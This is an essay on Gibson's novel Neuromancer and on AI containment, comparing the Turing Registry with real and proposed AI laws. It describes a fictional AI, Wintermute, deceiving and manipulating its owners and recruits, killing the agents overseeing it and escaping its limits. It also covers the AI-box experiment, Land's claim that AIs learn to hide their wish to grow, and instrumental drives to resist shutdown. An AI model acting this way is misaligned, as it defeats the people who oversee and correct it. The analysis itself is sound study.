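# William Gibson's Neuromancer: the Turing Police, Wintermute's escape and Gibson's views on AI

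## The novel, its author and earlier ideas about machines that outgrow control

*Neuromancer* is a science fiction novel by the American-Canadian writer William Gibson. Ace Books published it in New York in July 1984. Its main character, a computer thief named Case, takes a job from an employer he cannot identify. The employer turns out to be Wintermute, an artificial intelligence (AI) owned by a rich family, and the job is to free Wintermute from limits that people have placed on it. An international body called the Turing Registry keeps a register of AIs, and its agents, the Turing Police, stop them from becoming too clever. Critics mostly discuss the novel as a founding work of cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction that puts advanced technology in the hands of criminals in decaying cities. It is also a fairly detailed story about AI regulation and how it fails, written some forty years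 before governments began to pass laws on the subject.

### Gibson and the writing of the book

Gibson grew up in Wytheville, a small town in Virginia, went to Canada in 1967 and settled in Vancouver in 1972. He wrote his first story, "Fragments of a Hologram Rose", because a lecturer at the University of British Columbia would accept a story in place of a term paper. The obscure magazine *Unearth* bought it for $27. He drew on two later stories for the novel. Molly, the hired fighter who works beside Case, first appears in "Johnny Mnemonic" (1981), and cyberspace first appears in "Burning Chrome" (1982).

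Gibson invented cyberspace because he needed a setting for his stories and the usual choice, the spaceship, did not interest him. Walking past a video arcade in Vancouver, he saw teenagers so absorbed in the machines that they seemed to want to be inside them. He put this origin into the book, where a voice-over traces the technology back to "primitive arcade games". Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025), a blog review, quotes the line at more length.

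In 1981 the editor Terry Carr commissioned a novel from Gibson for the second run of the Ace Science Fiction Specials, a paperback series for writers new to the field. In his introduction to the book, *Neuromancer* (1984), Carr complains that most science fiction of the day reworked the plots of the fifties, and promises a story in which the criminal underground meets rich corporations, people "and not-quite-people". Gibson wrote the novel on a manual typewriter, without a firm outline, in what he later called "blind animal panic", and he rewrote the first two-thirds twelve times. He chose a heist plot because he thought a familiar pulp story would carry readers through a very unfamiliar world. A burglary needs a crew, so Wintermute, the AI at the centre of the book, acts mostly by manipulating people.

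The book came out as a cheap paperback original with little publicity and spread by word of mouth. It is the only novel to have won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards. Gibson had added a last sentence, in which Case never sees Molly again, to stop himself from writing a sequel, but he went on to write two, *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988).

In *The Sky Above the Port*, his introduction to the twentieth-anniversary edition, Gibson (2004) attributed the novel's long life to his "almost perfect ignorance of the technology I was extrapolating from". He thought the parts he had invented freely still looked fresh, while those based on some small real fact had dated, such as a rattling mechanical printer and Case's urgent demand for a modem. He also admitted that nobody in the novel's future has a mobile phone.

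The remark is about computers in general and why the book stayed in print, and Gibson may have been modest because he was introducing his own bestseller. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that he predicted the AI of the 2020s. He never explains how Wintermute works or how anyone built it. He did think through who owns an AI, who fears it and wants it held back, and what it can persuade people to do, none of which required computer science.

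Apple TV will release a series based on the novel on January 22, 2027, according to MacDonald's *Here's our first look at Apple TV's Neuromancer adaptation* (2026). In *'Neuromancer' Wants to Be More Than the Book's Legacy*, Carter (2026) writes that the series expands the story of the Tessier-Ashpools, the family that owns Wintermute. The expansion began with a suggestion from Gibson, who is an executive producer, according to *Neuromante, la serie Apple TV racconterà anche la storia che William Gibson...* (2026), on the Italian site Fantascienza.com.

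### The matrix, the crew and the two AIs

The story is set some decades after Gibson wrote it, and though the text gives no dates, he had the 2030s in mind. A short war has destroyed a few cities, and large corporations hold most of the power. The novel never names the United States. Case comes from the Sprawl, a single built-up region that runs from Boston to Atlanta.

People in this world work in the matrix, or cyberspace, a shared space where the contents of computers appear as shapes and lights. A user puts electrodes on the forehead, plugs them into a portable console called a deck, and perceives data as a landscape to move through. Gibson calls this a "consensual hallucination", meaning that all the users see the same unreal things. Billions of people use it lawfully every day. Wintermute's own system appears in the matrix as a plain cube of white light.

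Thieves such as Case enter the matrix to rob companies. Their main obstacle is ICE (Intrusion Countermeasures Electronics), defensive software that appears as a wall around data. A thief cuts through it with a program called an icebreaker. Some ICE can kill an intruder through the electrodes. McCoy Pauley, the hacker who trained Case, once tried to break through the ICE around an AI in Rio, and the trace of his brain activity went flat. He survived and became known as the Dixie Flatline.

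Pauley has died of other causes before the novel opens, and he joins the crew as a construct, a recording of his skills and personality in read-only memory. The construct talks, jokes and gives expert advice. When Case unplugs it and plugs it in again, it does not know who he is, and it can remember new events only if he connects it to a separate memory bank. It asks Case to erase it when the job is over. In Gibson's terms the construct is a fixed copy, something less than an AI, which no one expects to grow and the Turing Police have no reason to fear, though readers used to present-day chatbots may take it for one of the book's AIs.

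The rest of the crew are living people. Molly has mirrored lenses set over her eyes and blades under her fingernails. Armitage, who gives the orders and pays the bills, was once Colonel Willis Corto. Corto came back from a failed raid on the Soviet Union with his mind broken, and Wintermute built the calm, blank Armitage personality on top of what remained. Peter Riviera, a sadist who can project holograms, joins them in Istanbul. Their target is Tessier-Ashpool, a reclusive family corporation whose members spend much of their time frozen in the Villa Straylight, their home in orbit. Lady 3Jane, a cloned daughter, is awake when the crew arrives.

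The family owns two AIs. Wintermute, in Berne, plans and acts in the world and is driven to merge with its other half, Neuromancer, which is in Rio. Neuromancer has a stable personality of its own and does not want the merger.

At the start of the novel, Case cannot use the matrix because employers he stole from damaged his nervous system with a poison. Armitage finds him in Chiba, Japan, pays for a cure, and has the surgeons leave small sacs of the same poison in his arteries. The sacs will dissolve unless Case finishes the job in time. Case and Molly steal the Flatline's construct from a media company and work out that Wintermute is behind Armitage. The crew travels to Freeside, the orbital resort that contains the Villa Straylight. Molly goes into the villa to reach 3Jane, who can supply a password, while Case and the Flatline steer a Chinese military icebreaker through the family's ICE.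 Much of this goes wrong. Armitage's false personality breaks down and he dies, Riviera changes sides, and Neuromancer tries to keep Case in a simulated world with Linda Lee, a girlfriend who was murdered in Chiba. 3Jane eventually speaks the password, the two AIs merge, and Case gets his money and goes back to work.

### Containment and recursive self-improvement

The Turing Police in the novel practice what is now called containment, which means keeping an AI from acting or growing beyond limits that people set. Those limits can apply to the AI's reach, meaning the networks, machines, money and people it can affect. For example, an engineer might run a program on a computer with no network connection. Limits can also apply to the AI's ability, as with a law that forbids anyone to make it more intelligent. The Registry is most concerned with limits on ability. In an exchange that Angry Bear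 also quotes, Case tells Molly that the cleverest AIs are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get".

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI makes itself, or its successor, better at making further improvements. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster has improved itself once. The process becomes recursive when each improvement helps the program find the next.

### Good, Jones and Vinge

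The best-known early argument that such a process could run away from people comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) while he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records. The argument takes up one paragraph, and its steps are these:

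1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that people can design, and better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

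Given Good's definition, it is hard to deny that the machine would be the better designer. The weak point is his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, and every later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before it. The total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on. If *r* is one half, the total never gets past 2, and progress dies away even though the machine keeps redesigning itself. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Nothing in Good's paragraph fixes the value of *r*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later started from that paragraph in a long study of what he called "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He treated the size of that gain as an open problem.

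Good spends half a sentence on the condition that the machine be docile, but that condition contains the whole question of control. Most of his paper is about how memory and meaning might work in the brain, because he thought nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding human thought better.

Gibson's Turing Police exist to prevent what Good feared, and they destroy any AI that starts working out how to make itself smarter. Wintermute, however, grows in a single step by joining with a second machine that the family had already built. Gibson never shows it designing a successor, which is the mechanism Good described. The police are named after Turing, Good's old colleague, but this is no evidence that Gibson had read Good. By 1984 the idea was nearly twenty years old, and he could have met it anywhere in science fiction.

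The British novelist D. F. Jones came closer to Gibson's ending in *Colossus* (1966), in which a North American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain so that no one can interfere with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a line to it. The machines trade mathematics, pass beyond what any human mathematician knows, and begin to act as one. When the two governments cut the line, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it, and the machines rule from then on.

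In both novels, two AIs join and become something greater, against the wishes of people who want to keep them apart. Jones's officials give up control on purpose, because they think a machine nobody can switch off will deter an enemy better than a president would. In *Neuromancer*, by contrast, Wintermute has to get past police, laws and a locked house. Colossus also wants to govern and has the missiles to do it, while Gibson's joined AI gives Case no orders when it speaks to him at the end.

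The American writer Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) has more in common with *Neuromancer* than either of the earlier works does. Vinge's hackers, who call themselves warlocks, meet in an immersive virtual world called the Other Plane. They hide their real identities because anyone who learns a hacker's true name can force that hacker to obey. The government learns Mr. Slippery's true name and makes him hunt a newcomer known as the Mailman, who communicates only in text, after long delays, and recruits other hackers by promising them power. Mr. Slippery and his ally Erythrina suspect that the Mailman is an alien, but it is a program that the US National Security Agency wrote to protect government systems and left running by mistake. The program had grown slowly, and the delays hid that it could not imitate a human in real time.

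Vinge's *True Names*, which appeared three years before Gibson's novel, already has a hacker under duress, a data world that users enter with their senses, and an AI that works through human recruits who do not know what it is. It also ends with something like a construct, as the elderly programmer behind Erythrina moves her personality, piece by piece, into what is left of the Mailman. The largest difference is the source of the danger. Vinge's program developed by accident while nobody was watching, whereas Wintermute is registered and watched, and wants to escape because someone in the Tessier-Ashpool family designed it to want that.

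The dates and Gibson's own account suggest that he did not borrow from *True Names*, despite the strong resemblance. It came out in the year Carr commissioned *Neuromancer*, and by then Gibson was already writing about cyberspace in his short fiction. He has recalled assuming, when the idea came to him, that twenty or thirty other writers had also thought of it and were working on their own versions. The influences he usually names are William Burroughs, J. G. Ballard, Thomas Pynchon and Dashiell Hammett, along with Len Deighton's spy novels for basic craft. He has mentioned one earlier story about a murderous computer, Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), as an example of a world inside a machine.

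## How the Turing Police limit AIs, and how real rules compare

Gibson never sets out the law on AI in one place. Readers learn it in pieces from criminals: Case, the construct of the Dixie Flatline, and the Finn, who deals in stolen software. Three Turing agents add a little more when they arrest Case. The criminals may have some of it wrong, and the agents have reasons to mislead Case.

The name "Turing Police" is itself doubtful. When Gibson's characters explain the rules, they speak of "Turing heat", "Turing cops" and the Turing Registry, and nobody says "Turing Police" then or during the arrest. Study guides use the phrase freely. LitCharts' *Turing Police Quotes in Neuromancer* applies it to an agency that stops AIs from growing too powerful or self-aware, but nothing in those scenes supports the part about self-awareness. The agents never ask whether Wintermute is conscious. They care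 about how intelligent it is and whether it is about to become more so.

### Registration

Both of the family's AIs are on the Turing Registry. The Finn has Wintermute's registry numbers and explains that "Wintermute" is a recognition code. Anyone, including a thief, can evidently consult the Registry. While he was alive, the Flatline noticed a strange white cube above Rio, had his computer look it up, and learned that it was an AI and that a French company owned the mainframe.

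A Registry entry seems to give an AI's code, its owner and the location of its hardware, but perhaps not much about what the AI is like. The entry for the Rio machine does not include its real name. In a passage that LitCharts quotes, Case points out to that AI that a Turing code is not a name, and it calls itself Neuromancer only after that.

New York State is now setting up a register of its own. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, already enacted, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) must register by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reported that the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical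 safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost $1 million. Later ones can cost $3 million each, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

New York registers companies, however, rather than machines as Gibson's Registry does. China is closer to the novel here. Since 2022 its internet regulator has required companies to file details of certain algorithms and display the filing number it issues for each one. Public chatbots go through a similar process.

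The duty to report incidents has no equivalent in the novel. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists loss of control and a model deceiving its developer among the incidents that companies must report. Wintermute arguably escapes the Tessier-Ashpools' control and deceives them. Under a law like New York's, the family would have had to report these incidents to the state if it had noticed them.

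### A citizen that a company owns

The Finn says Wintermute has "limited Swiss citizenship" under the Swiss version of the Act of '53. Tessier-Ashpool owns its mainframe and original software. The Flatline finds this funny and compares it to owning Case's brain and everything Case knew, while Case's thoughts had Swiss citizenship.

The arrangement is less absurd than he makes it sound, because a corporation is also a legal person that other people own, and it can sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Gibson never says what Wintermute's citizenship allows it to do. That citizenship may be why the agents plan to put Wintermute on trial, since courts do not usually try equipment.

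The split also makes it hard to say who is responsible. When the Finn first suggests that an AI is behind Armitage, Case does not believe him, because AIs "aren't allowed any autonomy". Case assumes that the parent company is giving the orders. The Flatline later says he cannot see how anyone would tell the company's moves from the AI's own. A rule against autonomy helps hide Wintermute, because people who trust the rule look for a human culprit.

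No real country gives an AI this kind of status under general law. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a publicity gesture at an investment conference, and the government did not explain what rights came with it. The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law, House Bill 249, also denies it to plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects, which suggests that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature. In any of these states, a company could own Wintermute, as the Finn describes, but Wintermute could not be a citizen.

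### The ceiling on intelligence

Case tells Molly that some AIs are no brighter than dogs but still cost a fortune, and that the clever ones are mostly military. He doesn't mention a test or a number that defines how clever an AI may be, and the Registry seems to decide the limit itself.

The Flatline guesses that the crew's real job is to cut "the hard-wired shackles that keep this baby from getting any smarter". He is only partly right. Wintermute later tells Case that it cannot know the password that would complete the run. Even if Case learned the word and told Wintermute, the AI could not take it in, because the block is "hardwired in". Gibson does not make clear whether the Registry demanded this block or the family built it for its own reasons, so summaries that describe all of Wintermute's limits as Turing law go further than the text does.

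No American law in force sets a ceiling of this kind. The RAISE Act does set a threshold for training. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. A developer may exceed that figure by any amount, and doing so only brings the model under the Act. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the heaviest duties then fall on large developers. The figure measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough, indirect guide to what a model can do.

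California and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. 張 notes that Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by November 4, 2026.

A real cap on AI capability has only been proposed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment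 of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill's wording strongly supports this objection. "A broad range" of tasks is a low threshold when current models write software and prove theorems, and the clause about easy modification lowers it further. Supporters could reply that they want the limit set below today's best systems, and the pause suggests that some do. But they would then need to defend the bill as a ban on existing products. The Registry in the novel avoids this argument by never publishing a definition, so AI owners have to ask the police where the limit is.

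*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. These limits would slow an AI's growth without capping the level it could eventually reach.

### The shotgun

In his best-known remark, from the same conversation, the Flatline tells Case that an AI can work hard and find time to write cookbooks, but "Turing'll wipe it" the nanosecond it starts working out how to make itself smarter. He says that "every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead."

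This rule applies to the attempt, or even the thought, before any harm is done. For the threat to work as the Flatline describes it, someone has to follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and recognise the forbidden idea at once. The hardware also has to be in a known place, with no copies of the AI elsewhere.

The Flatline may mean the shotgun literally. Pulse weapons exist in this world, and the agents intend to erase him with one. Yet nobody fires anything at Wintermute, even after the Registry has learned enough to arrest its employees. The agents want to take it to court instead. Perhaps the Flatline, who died before any of this began, is repeating hackers' folklore. Or perhaps the trigger responds only to an AI that tries to redesign itself, and Wintermute is safe because it has hired people to do the work.

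The nearest law in force is the European Union's AI Act (2024), which allows the European Commission to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall takes a product off the market, but it does not require anyone to delete the model, and the company could go on using it in a laboratory.

The United States has only proposals and threats. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York has said the state could require an AI "kill switch". California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer, and one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR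 Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Of these, only the Sanders and Casar bill resembles the Flatline's description, because its new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

None of these measures singles out self-improvement as the Registry does. In November 2026, however, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a law would have to draw a line between ordinary programming with AI tools and self-improvement. Gibson did not have to draw that line, because the Flatline talks as if the police would know where it is.

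Destroying an AI would also be harder now than in the novel. Wintermute's mainframe is in Berne, where an agent could physically reach it. A company today may run the same model in many data centres at once. Once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), strangers hold copies that no regulator can recall.

### The arrest of Case

The agents are waiting in Case's hotel room on Freeside when he comes back one morning from a night of drugs. They look like the tanned young French holidaymakers he has seen around the resort, but their knuckles are old, and he realises surgeons have given them young faces. They call themselves Michele, Roland and Pierre. One of them says the charges "have to do with conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence".

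Michele and Roland explain how they found him, and nothing in their account involves watching Wintermute:

1. Case needed repairs to his nervous system that no clinic in Chiba had known how to do. After a black clinic, an unlicensed one, carried them out, its owner applied for seven basic patents on the process.
2. The patents gave the owner a controlling interest in three major medical research consortiums. Black clinics normally live off other people's discoveries, and this reversal "attracted attention".
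3. The agents traced Case to the Sprawl, lost him, and found him again as he was leaving for Istanbul.
4. They worked backwards and connected him with a riot at Sense/Net, the media company that owned the Flatline's construct. Sense/Net checked its stock for them and found the construct missing.
5. In Istanbul their work was "very easy", because Molly had made an enemy of Armitage's contact in the secret police.

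Michele thinks the repair may have been Wintermute's first mistake. It released a valuable piece of knowledge, and someone noticed that the knowledge had no plausible human source. This was good detective work, but it is little evidence that the shotgun is an effective safeguard. By the time the Registry acts, Wintermute has been assembling its team for years. The American state laws would not catch it this way, since they depend mostly on what developers report about themselves. The SAFE AI Act would add government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer.

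Case asks whether the agents have any jurisdiction on Freeside, which has its own security force. Roland answers that the treaties behind "our arm of the Registry" allow great flexibility, "and we create flexibility, in situations where it is required". The agents let Case choose between extradition to Switzerland, where he would be a pawn in the trial of an AI, and extradition to the Sprawl, where he would face charges over the data theft and a riot that killed fourteen people. They also claim to have Armitage in custody, but they are probably bluffing, since he turns up on his yacht soon afterwards.

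Then Michele loses patience. She tells Case that he has no care for his species. She says people dreamed for thousands of years of making pacts with demons, and only now are such pacts possible. She asks what price he would take for helping this thing "to free itself and grow", and tells him that he will come to Geneva and testify, or they will kill him on the spot.

Her argument works even without the demons. A person who bargains with a much more powerful being gets the reward alone, while everyone else shares the risk, so no private reward can justify the deal. This is a serious point, and Case has no answer to it, but it fits him badly. He did not go looking for a demon, and the sacs of poison in his arteries mean that he is hardly free to break the contract. The agents hold Case, who was hired for the job, at gunpoint, but they never ask about the family that owns Wintermute, at least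 not in English.

Michele's group also plans to erase the Flatline's construct, even though it cannot grow, and says Sense/Net is in trouble for "having owned such a thing". The Registry's powers evidently extend beyond AIs to some recordings of dead people, although Gibson does not say which ones or why.

No real treaty gives an international body the power to register AIs, arrest people or put an AI on trial, and under state laws against AI personhood, such as Utah's, an AI could not be a defendant. New York's attorney general can seek financial penalties from companies. The closest match to the charge against Case is again in the unpassed bill from Sanders and Casar, under which anyone who tries to get around its bans could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear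 weapons, and they want the United States to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Those agreements would be a first step toward something like the Registry. In the novel, Wintermute kills all three agents before they can get Case off Freeside, so Gibson never shows what their court would have done.

### What lawyers and philosophers have made of the Turing cops

The American lawyer Curtis Karnow used the name "Turing Registry" for a serious proposal in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. He worried that programs would interact in such complicated ways that a court could never work out who was at fault for an accident. Developers would submit a program to his registry for certification and pay a premium, as they would for insurance, and the registry would compensate people whom a certified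 program had harmed. Karnow kept Gibson's idea that intelligence is what makes an AI dangerous, but his registry would charge higher premiums for more intelligent programs, whereas the Turing Police in the novel limit how intelligent an AI can become.

The English philosopher Nick Land took the AI's side. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land belonged in the 1990s to a circle obsessed with Gibson's fiction, above all *Neuromancer*. Its members embraced accelerationism, the view that nobody could stop the rapid pace of technological change and that people should welcome it. Urbanomic, Land's publisher, counts "Meltdown" and "Cybergothic" among the period's exemplary essays. The *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings, describes a world in which "rogue AIs are pursued into labyrinthine crypts by Turing cops".

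Land sees the Turing cops as standing for every human attempt to keep control of technology, and he thinks they are bound to lose. The novel offers little evidence for that forecast, because Wintermute beats the police by Gibson's choice. Land makes a better argument in one of the essays, where he writes that AI will come into the world as somebody's property, with the Turing cops already waiting, and will have to be cunning from the start. If AIs are deleted for visibly wanting to grow, the survivors will be those that never wanted to and those that learned to hide it, and the police may be unable to tell them apart.

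## How Wintermute gets free, and how well the escape matches real AI

Wintermute takes at least twenty years to get free, and Case is there only for the last few weeks. The novel tells the earlier events out of order, mostly in the words of Wintermute, who is not a neutral witness. Wintermute even compiled the file on Colonel Corto that Case thinks he stole from a London database.

### The years of waiting

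Molly says Wintermute told her that at first it had only the Villa Straylight's security and custodial systems, which let it track objects. Twenty years before the heist, it saw somebody lose the key to a mechanical lock. It got an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a drawer, then killed him so that nobody would find the key. Gibson does not explain how it managed either with so little power.

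Wintermute also influenced the family. Case later imagines it as a ghost that whispered to 3Jane when she was a child and turned her away from the role her rank required. Wintermute admits it gave her "the odd hint" as she worked out how to tamper with the program that controlled the frozen sleep of her father, old Ashpool, the founder. It says the tampering finally drove him to kill himself.

Twenty hours before Molly meets Ashpool, the villa's core computers wake him and warn him that the family's AIs are mad. He promises to deal with it, but he has taken an overdose by the time Molly arrives, and she shoots him before it can kill him. 3Jane's brother, who might have understood the danger, is in Australia on business. The Flatline suspects Wintermute arranged the trip. Wintermute also blocks the villa's security systems when they try to go to full alert.

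The Tessier-Ashpools have made all this easier. The Flatline says every senior member of the family has riddled its data banks with "private scams and exceptions", and compares the result to a failing immune system. 3Jane has also been tampering with the villa's entrances for years. This is one of the more believable parts of the book, because anyone who runs a secure system has to worry about insiders who leave a way in for their own convenience.

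### Recruiting people and keeping them

Wintermute needed a person to act for it outside the villa, renting hotel rooms and meeting sellers. It found Corto in a French state institution, where doctors were giving schizophrenic patients small computers as an experimental treatment. Wintermute talked to Corto through his computer and built the Armitage personality on his memories of the failed raid, and the medical records list him as the experiment's only success.

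Wintermute manipulates each recruit in a different way. Armitage tells Case that he has fifteen sacs of poison in his arteries. Molly points out that no scan would show them, and that the threat "works either way". Molly herself is under no such threat and says she stays out of professional pride. After Riviera humiliates her with a hologram show, she guesses that Wintermute wants her to hate him enough to follow him into the villa. Wintermute speaks to the Rastafarians of Zion, an orbital settlement, as a prophetic voice and plays them dub music. They lend a tug and a pilot, though their elders half suspect that the voice is a false prophet.

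Wintermute speaks to Case in the form of people he knows, such as the Finn. It insists these are not masks. It has little personality of its own and needs a model of a real person to talk. It also uses psychological profiles to predict what people will do, with mixed results. It did not expect Molly to walk in on Ashpool, and Riviera, who boasts that its profiles are "only statistics", betrays the team. Wintermute says it mostly improvises and prefers "situations to plans", so calling the escape a master plan overstates how much of it Wintermute planned.

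Wintermute's main weapon is Kuang Grade Mark Eleven, a Chinese military icebreaker. When the program arrives, Case asks his computer who sold it. The seller is a Frankfurt company, Bockris Systems, which belongs to Reinhold Scientific of Berne. Three more steps up the chain of owners is Tessier-Ashpool, the family whose defences the program will attack. Kuang takes about six hours, gradually changing itself to resemble the ICE until the ICE no longer treats it as foreign.

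Case's arrest nearly ends the run. As the three Turing agents walk him across a bridge on Freeside, a pilotless light aircraft kills Pierre, hits the railing and sweeps Michele into the gorge. Roland chases Case as far as the trees, where a gardening robot drops on Roland. Wintermute, which could once only keep watch on a villa, can now kill with a resort's equipment, and Gibson never says when it gained this ability.

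Later Armitage's personality collapses, and Corto resurfaces, believing that he is still escaping from the Soviet Union. Wintermute lets him launch a lifeboat with its hatch open, and he dies. He was the only person who knew how to neutralise the poison in Case's body, so Case now depends on Wintermute directly. It promises him the enzyme, but only after the job is done.

### The lock and the password

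Wintermute can open electronic locks, and at one point it lets Case through a magnetic door even though he has the wrong chip. It can't open a lock that takes a metal key without a drone or a person to turn the key. It complains to Molly that the family's taste for nineteenth-century things has held it up for years.

The password is a better barrier. Someone has to speak it to a computer terminal shaped like a jewelled head, in a small room at the core of the villa, just as Kuang breaks through the ICE. The block that keeps Wintermute from knowing the word is a good engineering safeguard, because an AI cannot steal or guess a secret it cannot hold, and a human being must say the word in a particular place.

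The weak point is 3Jane, the person who knows the word. Molly's leg gives out and 3Jane's bodyguard captures her, so Wintermute sends Case and Maelcum, the pilot from Zion, to finish her part of the job. 3Jane has no need to reveal the word. Case tells her that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but that it will change something, and that otherwise she will end up like her father. She is unhappy enough to agree without any assurance that releasing Wintermute is safe.

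Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this weakness in 2002 by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with people who were determined not to release it. The first two let him out. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge his arguments, and a person playing an AI is weak evidence about how a real one would do. Still, the games show that even people who firmly intend to refuse, as 3Jane never did, can give in within a couple of hours.

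After the merger, the new mind tells Case and Molly through the head that it has altered the Turing records and erased the evidence of their crime, so the Registry evidently kept its files where an AI could reach them.

### Why Wintermute wants to merge

Wintermute does not know why it wants this. It compares itself to a salmon that has to swim upstream and tells Case, "I'm under compulsion myself." Near the end, Case decides that Marie-France Tessier, 3Jane's dead mother, must have built the compulsion in. She had commissioned both AIs and hoped they would make the family's decisions, but Ashpool killed her. Case's guess fits everything 3Jane says about her, but no one in the book confirms it.

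Researchers on AI risk usually give a different reason why an AI might resist its limits. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that can plan will probably achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and gains more resources and intelligence. It therefore has a reason to resist people who try to switch it off or hold it back, even if nobody gave it a wish for freedom. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it cannot win games while it is off.

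The argument shows that such an AI would have a reason to resist, but how strong that reason is depends on the AI. A system whose only goal is to finish a short task may lose more by fighting its operators than by stopping when they ask. Designers can also try to give an AI goals that include accepting correction, though nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

Wintermute is a poor example of Bostrom's argument, which concerns AIs that seek freedom as a means to something else. Wintermute wants the merger for its own sake, which makes freedom what Bostrom calls a final goal. It also seems ready to give up its own existence, which Omohundro expects an AI to protect. It tells Case that after the run "I don't exist", though it later says that its present parts will survive inside something larger. Its methods fit the argument better, because nobody built it to hide a key or kill police officers,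 and it does these things to reach its goal.

The AI Neuromancer behaves more as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. It fights the merger because it would lose its separate existence. William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) offers a clearer fictional example. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the novel's AI as a program that helps people word their emails to get the reply they want, and that gathers computing power and influence as it tries to protect its own future.

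### Whether the family split one AI to evade the law

The novel does not say that the Tessier-Ashpools divided a single AI in two because the Turing Registry would not have allowed the whole, though summaries often state this. Wintermute calls itself one part of a "potential entity", and compares talking to it with talking to a man whose brain lobes have been severed. The Turing agents charge Case with conspiring to augment an AI, so joining the two parts is clearly illegal. These details make it easy to suppose that the separation was a legal trick.

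The legal explanation is possible, but it is a reader's theory, and the text offers another that involves no trick. In Case's final account, Wintermute made decisions and changed things in the outside world, while Neuromancer was personality and immortality, a place where the dead could live on. Marie-France may have ordered two machines for two purposes and meant them to join later. Ashpool recalls paying billions for them more than thirty years before the heist, when AIs were "rather a racy concept", and Gibson never says how strict the rules were then.

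### What the merged mind does

Neuromancer tries to stop the merger by offering Case a life on a simulated beach, with a copy of Linda Lee who seems to think and feel as she did. He turns it down and goes back to the run.

Later, the merged mind appears to Case on a hotel room screen, still wearing the Finn's face. It says it is now the whole matrix. Case asks whether it is running the world, and it replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It adds that Marie-France could not have imagined what it would be like. It has found another of its own kind in radio signals from the Centauri system, which people recorded in the 1970s without understanding.

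Gibson gives no sign that the new mind repeatedly redesigns itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. It also shows little interest in helping or harming people. But readers have only its word that nothing has changed, and the sequels give reason to doubt that claim.

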